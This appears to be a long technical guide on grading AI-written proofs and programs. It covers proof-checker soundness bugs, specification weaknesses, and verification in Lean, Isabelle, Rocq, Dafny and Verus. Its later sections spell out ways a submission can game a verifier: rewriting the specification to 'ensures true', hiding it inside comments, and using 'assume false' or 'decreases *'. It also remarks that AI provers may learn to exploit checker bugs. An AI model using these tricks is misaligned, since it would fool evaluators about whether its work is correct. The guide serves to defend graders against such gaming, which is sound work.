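Participants in a Rocq forum discussion, *How can Coq accept an unsound proof if the kernel is correct?*, warn that modules can make `Print Assumptions` unreliable. They recommend also running `rocqchk`, a separate program that, according to Rocq Prover's manual, validates compiled libraries. It doesn't load plugins, and it starts with fresh memory. Fresh memory matters because tactics share memory with the main kernel, and a bug in Rocq's elaborator lets a sufficiently strange expression corrupt both that memory and the kernel's verdict.

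A clean exit from `rocqchk` is not enough, though. The source code in Rocq Prover's *package rocq-runtime* shows that `rocqchk` rechecks each definition under that definition's own settings, so it accepts `loop`. The grader should add the `-o` option, which prints all axioms and all definitions with a disabled check. This list covers everything the files load, so it may include axioms that the graded theorem never uses.

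Neither command reports the use of `vm_compute` or `native_compute`, Rocq's fast ways of checking a proof step by computation. Rocq treats both as part of the kernel, whereas Lean reports native evaluation as an axiom.

| Check | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the default build refuse a placeholder? | No, it prints a warning | Yes, except in Isabelle2025-1 | No |
| Where a placeholder appears | `#print axioms`, as `sorryAx` | `thm_oracles`, as `skip_proof` | `Print Assumptions`, under the lemma's name |
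| How to find added axioms | `#print axioms` | Search for `axiomatization` and ML code | `Print Assumptions` |
| Trusted compiled code | Listed as an axiom | Listed as an oracle | Part of the kernel, not listed |
| Recheck outside the original session | comparator, `lake check` | Run again, or record proof terms | `rocqchk -o` |

### Soundness problems in Isabelle

Paulson wrote a post about broken proofs in January 2026, and in July he wrote on Machine Logic that "a new and monstrous bug" might turn up in Isabelle tomorrow. He considers Isabelle's record good, but not as good as that of HOL Light or HOL4, two simpler systems with the same design. The known bugs show where the protected type does not help.

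In 2015 Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu showed that Isabelle accepted a circular pair of definitions. In their example, T is a type whose members are "true" and a truth value c, and c is then defined to mean "T has two different members". If c is true, T has only one member, so c is false. If c is false, T has two members, so c is true. Isabelle checked for circular definitions but missed those that passed through a type.

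People on Isabelle's mailing list disagreed about whether this was a kernel flaw. Kubota thought it clearly was and quoted Tobias Nipkow, another of Isabelle's leading developers, as saying that it "concerns and endangers the very core of what we are doing". Every inference in such a proof of `False` was valid, so a second program that checked only the inferences would have accepted it too. Isabelle now tracks dependencies through types as well.

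The following year Peter Lammich got Isabelle to prove a theorem using the theorem itself. To save time, Isabelle lets other work use a theorem while its proof is still running on another processor, so Lammich's proof could cite its own unfinished result. Makarius (2016), in *Circular reasoning via multithreading seems too easy*, quotes Lammich's report that every version since 2015 accepted the file, even in a full build, and describes the change he made to Isabelle in response. Lammich (2016), under the same title, found it "a bit scary" that his first naive attempt had worked. He objected that soundness should not depend on whether tool authors use multithreading correctly.

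Another fault hid unfinished proofs. Isabelle lets authors group types into classes, such as all types with an addition that obeys certain laws. If someone used `sorry` to show that a type belonged to a class, theorems derived from that membership lost the tag. Kubota used this to obtain `False` with no visible trace of `sorry`. Makarius fixed the fault in August 2019, which made Isabelle 2 to 10 percent slower, and wrote that Isabelle could now "officially claim" to track oracles in the kernel. A grader should not trust an oracle list from an older version.

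Paulson doubts that such bugs do much damage in practice. In an exchange with Schmalz and Mark, he wrote that he had never seen a soundness bug spoil a piece of work, but had seen many pieces spoiled by unrealistic models, wrong axioms or proofs of irrelevant properties. His experience supports spending most of a grader's time on the statement. It is less reassuring about AI systems trained against a checker, because they may learn to exploit its bugs.

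### The dispute over stored proofs

Paulson's skepticism about second checkers is part of a larger argument about what a kernel should contain. In Lean and Rocq, the kernel has built-in rules for data types and recursive functions. The HOL systems derive these from a few basic principles. For example, Isabelle constructs the even numbers as the smallest set that contains 0 and contains n + 2 whenever it contains n, then proves that this set has the expected properties. If the code for the construction has a bug, the proof fails, but the bug does not introduce a contradiction.

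Paulson borrows Bertrand Russell's terms and calls the first approach theft and the second honest toil. He points out that the bug behind the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture was in Lean's built-in handling of data types, and that several Rocq bugs came from recursive functions in its kernel. Since the systems that store proofs also have these large kernels, he concludes that stored proofs take up memory and also go with weaker soundness. The export of the Riemann hypothesis proof shows how large stored proofs can get.

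The history of bugs supports Paulson's preference for a small kernel, but it provides less evidence about storing proofs. Isabelle can record proof terms without adding any rules to its logic. Paulson admits he is not sure why type theories need so much built in.

De Moura also wanted a minimal kernel. According to his slides, one of Lean's original design principles was that independent checkers should be easy to write. In a June presentation, Lean (2026) argues that disagreements between such checkers reveal bugs "that neither would catch alone". De Moura answers that the file in the Collatz case needed two unrelated bugs, and nanoda's later successes have weakened Paulson's case against second checkers. Writing a checker can also help find bugs. Carneiro reports that work on verifying lean4lean exposed a soundness bug, which the developers then fixed.

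Stored proofs let someone grading untrusted AI output check a proof without running the submitter's code in the same process, or at all. They also let many people check exactly the same object, as the volunteers did with the Riemann hypothesis export. For such a grader, these are stronger reasons to store proofs than the number of bugs a second kernel catches. Isabelle's design works very well when the person running it also wants a correct proof, but a grader of AI submissions is often not in that position.

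### Choosing a system

Most AI provers and benchmarks now use Lean, and its checking tools are the best suited to untrusted submissions, so it is the sensible default for new mathematics. Isabelle and Rocq are still used in AI work. The miniF2F competition problems also exist in Isabelle, and PutnamBench, a benchmark drawn from a North American undergraduate competition, has statements in all three languages. In June 2026 researchers reported improvements to a language-model prover for Isabelle, which they tested on verifying Bitcoin's consensus protocol. Isabelle gives such a prover strong automation, especially Sledgehammer, which sends a goal to outside provers and then rebuilds their answer through Isabelle's kernel, so the outside provers don't have to be trusted.

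A grader should prefer Isabelle or Rocq when it already has the definitions that the task needs. Isabelle's official collection of applications is the Archive of Formal Proofs. The talk *Isabelle as System Platform for the Archive of Formal Proofs* (Makarius, 2023) explains that the archive is maintained together with the base system. The operating system kernel seL4 was also verified in Isabelle. Rocq has CompCert, a C compiler proved to produce machine code that behaves as the source program requires. To grade a claim about seL4 or CompCert in Lean, someone would first have to translate its definitions and audit the translation, which could take far more work than learning a few new commands.

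Paulson recommends HOL Light, HOL4 or Candle (a verified version of HOL Light) when soundness matters most. These are good choices for a theorem that needs little background, but most AI-written proofs depend on libraries that the grader would have to rebuild in those systems.

Checking a short and important result in two systems can be worthwhile. On July 20, 2026, Alpöge announced an AI-assisted counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which says that certain polynomial maps always have polynomial inverses. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz verified it in Isabelle the same day (*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, 2026), while others did so in Lean. The two systems have different logics and unrelated kernels, so one bug is very unlikely to explain both passes. The second check took little work because the counterexample is an explicit map, which can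 be verified with little more than polynomial arithmetic.

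## Deciding whether a program can be graded by proof

A mathematics paper states its theorems, but most programs come without an exact statement of what they should do. A grader therefore has to find out whether anyone can write such a specification, and how much of what people want from the program it would cover. The grader also has to know what the proof leaves out, because the program's behavior also depends on the compiler, operating system and processor.

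### Sorting software tasks

One way to sort tasks is to imagine showing two competent engineers an input and the program's output. If they would always agree on whether the output is right, and could say why without describing how the program works, the task probably has a complete specification. If they would agree only that certain outcomes are wrong, such as a crash, a proof can rule out those outcomes but can't show that any other output is right. If they would need to ask the users first, a proof can't settle whether the output is right.

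| Task | What a specification can require | What a proof of it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting | The output is in order and contains exactly the input's items | Speed and memory use |
| Parsing a format with a formal grammar | The parser accepts exactly the valid texts and reads each one correctly | Whether its error messages help |
| Compression | Decompressing gives back the original | How much space it saves |
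| Cryptographic primitive | The output matches the published formula | Whether the running time reveals the key |
| Old code that reads untrusted files | No file makes it crash or write outside its own memory | Whether it reads valid files correctly |
| Recommendations | Items that a user has blocked never appear | Whether the suggestions are any good |

Most products combine several kinds of task, so the grader should decide separately whether each part can be graded by proof. For example, a proof can show that an online shop calculates the total on the bill correctly, but people may still need to try out the checkout page.

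When nobody has written a specification, a slow and simple program can sometimes serve as one. De Moura wrote a three-line function that applies an operation to every element of a tree. He asked an AI system for a version that would not run out of memory on deep trees, with a proof that it computes the same result. The AI returned 70 lines of code and proof, but a reader can learn what the new version computes from the original three lines.

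### Programs with only partial specifications

A parser in Linux's camera driver shows what a partial property can and can't establish. It reads the description that a USB camera sends about itself, once to count how much memory to reserve and again to fill that memory. In one version, the second pass could write more than the first had counted, and attackers used this flaw to unlock phones. *Hardening Linux's C Code* (Klaus, 2026) describes how a team rewrote the parser in Rust with AI help, translated it into Lean and proved that the count is never too small.

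In August, the team was still four lemmas short of proving the larger theorem, that the parser never stops with an error on well-formed input. An AI prover had also found a counterexample to the team's first version of the counting lemma, which had looked obviously true. In the counterexample, a running total grew too large for its data type.

The parser also had a bug that this kind of proof does not address. It computes the size of a video frame as bits per pixel times width times height, divided by 8, in 32-bit arithmetic. At 32 bits per pixel and 16,384 by 8,192 pixels, the product is 2³², which wraps around to zero, so the driver records a frame size of zero. The C original and the Rust version both produced the same wrong size. The error does not violate memory safety, so a proof of memory safety would not have caught it.

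Even a partial property can require several decisions, and each set of choices gives a different theorem. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives the example of a queue that several parts of a program use at the same time. Someone has to decide whether the proof should cover memory safety, the order in which items leave the queue, or lock freedom, which guarantees that at least one part of the program can always make progress. Someone also has to decide which operations other parts can interrupt and whether a request for memory can fail.

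### Programs with no agreed specification

In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat. Engineers can say precisely what an engine should do, but a good seat depends on guidelines, taste and what buyers ask for. A grader can still prove particular facts about an interface, such as that a disabled button does nothing, but Keles argues that no single notion of correctness covers the whole interface. The same is true of recommendation quality or fitness for a customer's purpose.

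Python, one of the most widely used programming languages, also lacks a precise specification. It has a reference manual, but in practice its meaning is whatever CPython, the standard program for running it, does. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had AI agents copy CPython's functions into Lean, test each copy against the real program on tens of thousands of inputs, and prove theorems about it. By November they had covered 16 percent of CPython and produced 418 bug reports, including about 55 on faults that could crash CPython or corrupt memory.

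This approach gives a grader something exact to check a new implementation against, but only Python's developers can decide whether CPython's behavior in an odd case is intended.

### What stands between a proof and a running system

A proof may concern a description of the program that doesn't match the program. Tolmach and Klaus cite SysMoBench, a benchmark in which AI models describe real systems in TLA+, a modeling language. For the database Etcd, Claude essentially returned the textbook version of the method Etcd uses. The description passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Leading models scored near 100 percent for syntax but only about 46 percent for agreement with the real code.

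The grader should therefore ask what produced the description of the program. A translator such as Aeneas, which turns Rust into Lean, applies fixed rules, so fixing a bad rule fixes every translation that uses it. If a person or a language model wrote the description, the grader can run it and the program on the same inputs and compare the results. This test can find mismatches but doesn't rule out others.

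Even if the description matches the source code, a compiler has to turn that code into machine instructions, and this step can change the program's results. Klaus's team first compiled the old camera code without a setting that the Linux kernel uses, which determines what happens when a number grows too large. Without it, the same source code gave different results, and the team had to rebuild its test version to match the kernel.

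The finished program relies on code that the proof may not cover, including its libraries, the language's runtime and the operating system. A proof also usually assumes that the processor behaves as its manual describes, but hardware can have faults.

Other assumptions concern how people use the program. A theorem about inputs below some size doesn't apply to larger ones. A theorem about a single thread doesn't rule out errors when two threads change the same data at once. A theorem about results usually leaves out timing, so a correct encryption routine can still leak its key to someone who measures how long it takes, and a correct controller can respond too late.

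Proving the property directly about the compiled program, called the binary, removes some of these assumptions. The proof does not depend on the compiler, and the same processor model works for every programming language. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reports such a proof for a complete Linux program on x86, the processor family in most PCs and servers. Keles considers this real progress but points out that the trusted base is still huge, because it includes models of both the processor and Linux.

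SP1 produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. An Ethereum Foundation audit compares what SP1's developers announced with what their Lean code assumes. Some assumptions are standard, such as the correctness of Lean's kernel. But the developers also assumed that memory behaves consistently and that the mechanism connecting SP1's separately verified components works. An error in that mechanism could make the system fail even if every component's proof is correct.

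### seL4

The operating system kernel seL4 is the classic example of a substantial program with a complete specification. Its developers proved in Isabelle that about 8,700 lines of C do exactly what the specification requires, for every input. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), the proof took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines, or 23 lines for each line of C.

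The original proof covered only the C code. microkerneldude's *seL4 on RISC-V verified to binary code* (2021) describes two risks this left. The compiler could be faulty or compromised, or its developers could interpret the rules of C differently from the kernel's developers. In 2021 the project removed both risks for RISC-V processors by proving that the binary behaves as the C code requires. The processor still has to work correctly, and applications running on seL4 can still have bugs.

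### The 123 libraries

In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem announced proofs of a much narrower property for a much larger body of software. They started from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source libraries by fuzzing, which means running code on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. Each test has an entry point, a small program that passes the input to some of the library's functions. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) explains how Claude turned these tests into proofs.

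The theorems cover 239 entry points in 123 libraries, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports. For each one, the compiled test program exits normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. This holds for a program that:

- runs on a RISC-V processor;
- has a single thread;
- contains all its library code in one file;
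- has a fixed amount of memory;
- runs on a version of Linux that behaves as the model assumes.

Rocq's kernel checked the proofs. The result is much stronger than years of fuzzing without a crash, because it covers every input within the limit. But it doesn't show that any of the 123 libraries is free of bugs. The theorem doesn't cover functions that no entry point calls. An image library that turned every picture into a blank rectangle could also pass, unless the test contained an assertion about the output.

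The proof also may not cover the version a user runs. Claude patched bugs it found along the way, so some theorems are about the repaired code, and anyone still running the old version has no guarantee. People who run a library on an ordinary PC also have a different binary from the one in the proof. If both binaries come from the same source code, the proof is good evidence about the PC version, but the theorem doesn't formally apply to it.

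Anthropic is publishing the proofs for targets that needed no changes and specifications for targets it could not prove. It has invited others to check its work.

### lean-zip and the bug beneath it

De Moura's slides from March 2026 describe lean-zip, the AI-written compression library mentioned earlier, as proved "For every possible input." The theorem on a later slide has a size limit. In simplified form, it is:

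```
theorem roundtrip (data : ByteArray) (level : UInt8)
    (h : data.size < 2 ^ 30) :
    decompress (compress data level) = .ok data
```

If the data is smaller than 2³⁰ bytes, about a gigabyte, compressing it at any level and then decompressing it gives back the original. This theorem would also hold for a program that never made anything smaller. It also does not cover what happens when someone gives `decompress` a file that `compress` did not produce, as an attacker would.

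kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an unusually fair test of the library. Its author removed the theorems and documentation, so that Claude would not know that anyone had verified the code, and told Claude to attack it. In about 19 hours, 16 fuzzers ran the program nearly 106 million times. They found no memory errors in the verified code, but they did find the two bugs mentioned earlier.

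The part without a specification was the code that opens ZIP archives, which accepted the size listed for an archive's contents without checking it. A 156-byte file that listed several exabytes of contents could make the program run out of memory and crash.

The runtime bug was an integer overflow. To store n bytes, Lean's runtime reserves n + 24 bytes of memory, but it calculates this sum in 64-bit arithmetic, which wraps around at 2⁶⁴. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the result is 23. The runtime then reserves 23 bytes and reads up to n bytes into them, overwriting whatever comes next in memory. A crafted 156-byte ZIP file was again enough to trigger the bug.

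No theorem about lean-zip could have revealed this bug, because Lean's logic treats an array as a sequence of bytes and does not model memory allocation. The bug affected every version of Lean at the time, and a fix was pending when the account appeared.

A grader describing lean-zip accurately would say that compression followed by decompression preserves data under a gigabyte, provided that Lean's compiler and runtime work. The grader would add that nobody has proved anything about the archive reader. For all such claims, Keles wants people to say which properties of which program they have verified instead of calling the software "formally verified."

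The lean-zip findings fit an older pattern. In 2011, Xuejun Yang and colleagues used Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs, to test C compilers, including CompCert, the verified compiler mentioned earlier. As kirancodes.me recounts, they found no bugs in CompCert's verified optimization passes but some in its front end, which was then unverified. Testing can't show that the verified parts were free of bugs, but both cases suggest that a grader should direct ordinary testing at whatever the theorems leave out.

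A verification can also contain mistakes. De Moura mentions that Veil, a Lean-based tool for checking distributed systems, found an inconsistency that two other tools had missed in an earlier verification of the Rabia protocol.

### How AI has changed the cost

The seL4 team verified about 435 lines of C per person-year. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) reports that the proofs for CompCert were eight times as long as the compiler. Verification took so much work that most software went without it. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argued that AI would change this because language models are unusually well suited to writing proofs. If a model writes an invalid proof, the proof checker rejects it and the model tries again. He also expected demand for verification to grow, since he would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it.

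Much of this has already happened. The work on the 123 libraries took a few weeks. The title of Smith (2026), *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*, gives the length of the proofs, although Keles puts the same project at a billion lines. Showing that a program never crashes is a much smaller task than showing that it does everything its specification requires, so these figures don't mean that AI could have verified seL4 in a few weeks.

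A project from November is closer to seL4 in ambition. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) proved security properties of the software behind the messaging app Signal, at the level of machine code. One is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys can't read earlier messages. The proofs cover a small test program for one-to-one messaging that uses Signal's library, not the whole library (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness*, 2026).

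Proofs have to be maintained even when they become easier to write. The engineers who write Microsoft's cryptographic library SymCrypt keep optimizing it for particular hardware, and the people verifying it have to adapt their proofs to each rewrite. AI can probably take over much of this work when the specification stays the same. If the intended behavior changes too, someone has to revise the specification first.

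It has also become harder to know which claims to believe. Keles argues that when a proof took years, researchers staked their reputations on it, reviewers studied it, and others built on it, which exposed some of its mistakes. He guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of supposedly verified software by perhaps a thousand, far more than the same few experts can examine.

The main work that remains is therefore for people to check what the proof assumes. In the Signal project, AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which Lean's kernel checked. The result also depends on about 26,000 lines of specifications and rules for the processor, and the kernel can't check whether these match what Signal's users need or how the chip behaves.

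## Checking a program against its specification in Dafny, Verus and Lean

Grading a program by proof involves a specification, the code, and a proof that the code meets the specification. An AI system may write one, two or all three. The grader can set the specification in advance if the system writes only the code and the proof, but if the system also writes the specification, a pass may mean very little.

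### A sorting function that returns an empty list

This Dafny program is supposed to sort a list of whole numbers:

```
predicate Sorted(s: seq<int>) {
  forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |s| ==> s[i] <= s[j]
}

method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (r: seq<int>)
  ensures Sorted(r)
{
  r := [];
}
```

The input is `a` and the output is `r`. The `ensures` line is a postcondition, a condition the result must satisfy. Here it requires that no item in `r` is larger than a later one. The code ignores the input and returns an empty list. Dafny accepts it because an empty list has no items in the wrong order.

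Some obvious repairs are still too weak. If the postcondition also requires `r` to contain the same values as `a`, a program can turn [1, 1, 2] into [1, 2]. If it requires the same length as well, [1, 2, 2] is still allowed. The output has to be a permutation of the input, which means that every value occurs equally often in both. Dafny can express this with multisets, which record how often each value occurs but not the order:

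```
  ensures multiset(r) == multiset(a)
```

With this second postcondition, Dafny rejects the program, since an empty list is not a permutation of [5].

AI-written specifications contain the same mistake. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that should return a shortest list from a collection. The generated postcondition requires the result to have the minimum length but does not require it to come from the collection, so it allows [9] for a collection containing [1, 2] and [3].

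### How a verifier turns code into logical conditions

A real sorting program needs a loop. The one below takes items from `a` one at a time and inserts each into a list that is already sorted:

```
method Insert(s: seq<int>, x: int) returns (t: seq<int>)
  requires Sorted(s)
  ensures Sorted(t)
  ensures multiset(t) == multiset(s) + multiset{x}

method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (r: seq<int>)
  ensures Sorted(r)
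  ensures multiset(r) == multiset(a)
{
  r := [];
  var k := 0;
  while k < |a|
    invariant 0 <= k <= |a|
    invariant Sorted(r)
    invariant multiset(r) == multiset(a[..k])
  {
    assert a[..k+1] == a[..k] + [a[k]];
    r := Insert(r, a[k]);
    k := k + 1;
  }
  assert a[..k] == a;
}
```

The `requires` line is a precondition, which the caller must guarantee. `Insert` works only on a sorted list, so Dafny must prove that `r` is sorted before each call in `Sort`. After the call, Dafny can assume the postconditions of `Insert`. A method's preconditions and postconditions are called its contract. Dafny checks `Sort` using only the contract of `Insert`, so the listing can leave out the code of `Insert`.

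A verifier cannot follow a loop through every possible number of rounds. The author therefore supplies loop invariants, facts that hold before the first round and after every round. The third invariant above says that `r` contains exactly the first k items of `a`, in some order. From these annotations Dafny generates verification conditions, logical statements that together imply that the program meets its contract. The main ones for this loop are:

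1. At the start, the empty list is sorted and contains the first 0 items of `a`.
2. If the invariants hold and k is less than the length of `a`, they still hold after one more round.
3. If the invariants hold and the loop has ended, `r` is sorted and is a permutation of `a`.

Position k must also exist in `a`, each call must satisfy the precondition of `Insert`, and the loop must end, which it does because the number of remaining items shrinks every round.

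If the author omits the third invariant, the last condition does not follow, and Dafny rejects a correct program. A rejection therefore means only that the verifier found no proof. The code may still be correct, so writing the proof is a separate skill from writing the code.

Verus works in much the same way on Rust programs. Because Rust's machine integers have limited size, it also generates conditions that rule out overflow. Verus does its verification before the program runs and adds no run-time checks.

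### What the solver proves and what it may miss

Dafny and Verus pass these conditions to an SMT solver, normally Z3. An SMT solver is an automatic prover that combines logic with built-in rules for arithmetic and data structures. To prove that assumptions imply a conclusion, it searches for values that make the assumptions true and the conclusion false. If it shows that no such values exist, the condition is proved.

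No method can decide whether every statement about all lists or all numbers is true, so solvers use patterns, called triggers, to decide when to apply a general fact. Portland State University's *Example of Axiomatizaton and Trigger-based rewriting* describes an insertion sort proof that needed an extra line stating that a nonempty list equals its first item followed by the rest. The line is obvious, but it gave the solver the expression that triggered the facts it needed. The two `assert` lines in the listing above serve the same purpose. Dafny proves such lines before using them, so they are safe.

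A solver may also run out of time. Small changes elsewhere in a project can affect the solver's search, so a proof that used to work may time out. Chugh's *Linear Ghost Types* describes timeouts in large projects that come and go depending on which lemma someone edited last.

An unstable proof, such as one the solver finds in only one run out of ten, is as sound as any other, but the next grader may be unable to reproduce it. A grader should fix the versions of the verifier and solver, set the limits in advance, and repeat timed-out runs with more time. Wang and colleagues first allowed 20 seconds per attempt, then retried unfinished attempts with larger limits, and recorded any that still did not finish as unresolved. Avoiding reasoning that solvers handle badly also helps. An older Dafny manual on linuxmanpag.es describes an option that limits Z3's reasoning about multiplication and division.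 This makes more work for the author but gives more predictable results.

### The same check in Lean

In Lean, the sorting program is an ordinary function, and its correctness is a theorem about that function:

```
theorem sort_correct (xs : List Int) :
    (sort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) ∧ (sort xs).Perm xs
```

The first half of the specification requires the output to be in order, and the second requires it to be a permutation of the input. Without the second half, a function that always returns `[]` could be proved to meet the specification in one line.

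Lean differs from Dafny and Verus mainly in what a user has to trust. A Dafny pass depends on the translation, the solver, and the facts about lists and multisets that Dafny supplies to the solver. Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, point out that anyone can recheck a Lean proof from the file alone, whereas a Verus pass can be rechecked only in Verus.

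To make Verus's trusted base more reliable, *VerusBelt* (Hance, Elbeheiry and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical foundation for the special types that Verus adds to Rust. This addresses the design of Verus's rules, but a programming mistake in Verus or Z3 could still let a program that violates its specification pass.

Velvet, a verifier built as a Lean library, takes programs written in the style of Dafny, with contracts and loop invariants, and turns each condition into a Lean theorem. Lean has also checked a proof that these theorems together imply that the program is correct. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (Feng, Kurin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a method that tests whether a number is not prime. The method produces 15 conditions, and automation proves 14 of them. The last one needs a fact about divisors and square roots, which a person or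 an AI prover can prove in Lean. In Dafny, the programmer would have to keep adding hints until the solver found the proof.

Vermilion brings the same idea to Verus. Sergey (2026) announced it in September as an experimental Lean backend, built over two weekends. It presents Verus's verification conditions as readable Lean theorems, which the user can prove by hand or with a solver, Lean's own automation, Mathlib or an AI system. If a condition times out, a grader can read it and see what is missing. The grader still has to trust the translation from Rust to the Lean theorems. With any such tool, the grader should also run the usual axiom check, because a solver's answer that Lean accepts without checking enters the proof as an axiom.

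### How to audit a specification

The simplest audit is to try the specification on programs whose quality is already known. The correct program should pass, and wrong ones should fail:

| Program | Output must be sorted | Output must be a sorted permutation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct insertion sort | Passes | Passes |
| Returns an empty list | Passes | Fails |
| Returns the right number of zeros | Passes | Fails |
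| Sorts but drops duplicates | Passes | Fails |
| Returns the input unchanged | Fails | Fails |

Wrong programs used to test a specification should be very simple, because one with a complicated loop may fail only because nobody supplied its invariants. *AxDafny* (2026) used simple wrong programs on its benchmark of 250 competitive-programming problems. It reports that no unfinished program passed, and that no program returning a constant or empty output passed in the 234 cases where that test applied. A language model had also compared the specifications with the original problems and flagged 14 of the 250 as mismatches, which the team then revised.

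A grader can also test a specification on examples before anyone has written a program. Feng and colleagues run three checks for each example:

1. The input satisfies the precondition.
2. The right output satisfies the postcondition.
3. No other output satisfies the postcondition for that input.

In their example, a function should return true exactly when an array is a rotated version of a sorted one. The draft postcondition said only that if the result is true, the array has this property. On the array [1, 2, 3], the first two checks passed, but the third failed because the answer "false" also satisfied the postcondition. A function that always returned false would therefore have met the specification. For problems with several right answers, such as finding any shortest path, the third check has to use outputs known to be wrong instead.

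Running examples against a specification can catch errors that a reader misses. *AfterVibe* (2026) cites a finding from the Verus-SpecGym benchmark that this method caught errors language models had overlooked. But examples cover only some cases. Wang and colleagues deliberately changed 943 contracts, and their examples detected 82 percent of the changes. One change they missed removed the condition that N must be positive. Every invalid example with N = 0 also broke another rule, so the changed contract still rejected it.

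### Preconditions that exclude too much

A precondition can also make a specification worthless. If no input satisfies it, the contract is vacuous and every program meets it. For instance, no list has a negative length, and Dafny can prove this:

```
lemma NoValidInput(a: seq<int>)
  requires |a| < 0
  ensures false
{}
```

If a lemma of this form verifies, the precondition is contradictory. If it fails, the grader learns little, because the solver may have missed the contradiction. The grader can reliably show that the precondition is satisfiable by proving that a specific input satisfies it.

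One such input is not enough. If the contract for `Sort` had `requires Sorted(a)`, many lists would satisfy it, but the program could return its input unchanged and still pass. The grader should therefore include ordinary inputs such as [3, 1, 2] among the examples, along with the smallest and largest inputs that users will need.

Strong preconditions also cause trouble in use, because unverified code that calls the program may violate them. The Verus guide recommends putting no preconditions on functions that outside code can call. If one is necessary, the author can add a wrapper that checks it at runtime. The option `-V check-safe-api` tests whether a library is safe to call from any unverified code that avoids Rust's `unsafe` features.

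Two other approaches use proofs to find problems with specifications. *Static coverage in deductive software verification* describes a method for Dafny that finds which parts of a program and its specification a proof used. A line of code that the proof didn't use is either unreachable or unconstrained by the specification. For the empty-list program, a warning that the input plays no role would point to the missing permutation requirement. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark of whole software repositories, separates faulty tasks from agent failures by letting AI agents submit a proof that a task is faulty. An agent can prove that no program satisfies a specification, that several specifications contradict each other, or that the reference program violates them.

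### Keeping the specification out of the submitter's reach

An AI system that can edit the specification can make any program pass, for example by replacing a postcondition with `ensures true`. The grader should therefore keep the specification, including definitions such as `Sorted`, where the submitter cannot change it, as with comparator's challenge file. It should insert only the submitted code and proof.

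*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for checking submissions that contain the whole file, including the specification. The system extracts the specification and requires it to match the original exactly. It rejects stronger clauses as well as weaker ones, because a stronger precondition makes the task easier.

If a submission is inserted into a template as separate pieces, it could open a comment in one piece and close it in the next, making the specification between them part of the comment. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, anticipated this trick but never saw a model use it. A university Verus course has rules that would prevent it. Students may edit only between marked points and may not use comments that can span several lines (Saarland Informatics Campus, *Setting up Verus,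 documentation, and how to submit take-home exercises*).

A specification can also reveal the solution. If it defines the correct output using a function that sorts the list, the submission may be able to call that function. Dafny and Verus let the author mark such functions as ghost code, which exists only for the proof and cannot run in the finished program. Bursuc and colleagues say this only partly solves the problem, since a model can still copy the method.

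### How often specifications are weak

In the largest measurement, Wang and colleagues had several AI systems write contracts and proofs for 762 Rust tasks. Verus accepted 7,081 of the results that contained the required function. Only 42 percent of these passed three further checks: the contract had to be nontrivial, give the right verdict on examples, and be equivalent to a reference contract.

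The other 58 percent were not necessarily wrong, because for many of them Verus had only failed to prove the equivalence. About 24 percent of the accepted contracts had a fault, judged against the reference, that was demonstrated by a counterexample or a proof of triviality. The team also reviewed 61 suspicious references and labeled 36 of them as probably defective. The models were well behind today's best, so current systems may do better.

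Verus proved only 104 of the 7,081 contracts (1.5 percent) to be trivial, but the rate depended heavily on the system. Two workflows used the same model, GPT-4o. One passed verification slightly more often (77 percent against 73 percent), but about 13 percent of its contracts had a postcondition that was always true, compared with 0.4 percent for the other. Ranking the two by verified programs would therefore have favored the workflow that wrote more of these empty postconditions.

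Published benchmarks also contain weak specifications. In a sample of successful solutions, Bursuc and colleagues found that roughly 9 percent of the specifications were too weak and another 15 percent were poor translations. *ExVerus* (2026) reports that many tasks in a set translated from Dafny to Verus had conditions that were always true, and that only 67 tasks remained after filtering.

The number of specification errors found depends heavily on how thoroughly someone checks. CLEVER is a benchmark of 161 programming problems in Lean. Random testing by Feng and colleagues flagged 18 of its specifications. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026), AI agents that tried to complete the proofs found arguable errors in 80, more than four times as many, and CLEVER's creators accepted every finding. Testing is still worth doing first, since it takes little effort.

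### Assumptions that a verifier accepts without proof

Even with a perfect specification, a submission can tell the verifier to skip the hard part. This version of `Sort` verifies:

```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (r: seq<int>)
  ensures Sorted(r)
  ensures multiset(r) == multiset(a)
{
  r := [];
  assume {:axiom} false;
}
```

Dafny accepts a condition marked `assume` without proof, so `assume false` can make any postcondition verify. Adding `{:axiom}` marks the assumption as deliberate and turns off the usual warning, so a grader cannot rely on warnings alone.

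Switching off the termination check has a similar effect:

```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (r: seq<int>)
  ensures Sorted(r)
  ensures multiset(r) == multiset(a)
  decreases *
{
  while true decreases * {}
}
```

This program never returns, so it never gives a wrong answer. Dafny accepts it because `decreases *` permits a method or loop to run forever.

These are the main constructs that a grader should look for:

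| Tool | Construct | What the tool accepts without proof |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | `assume` | The stated condition |
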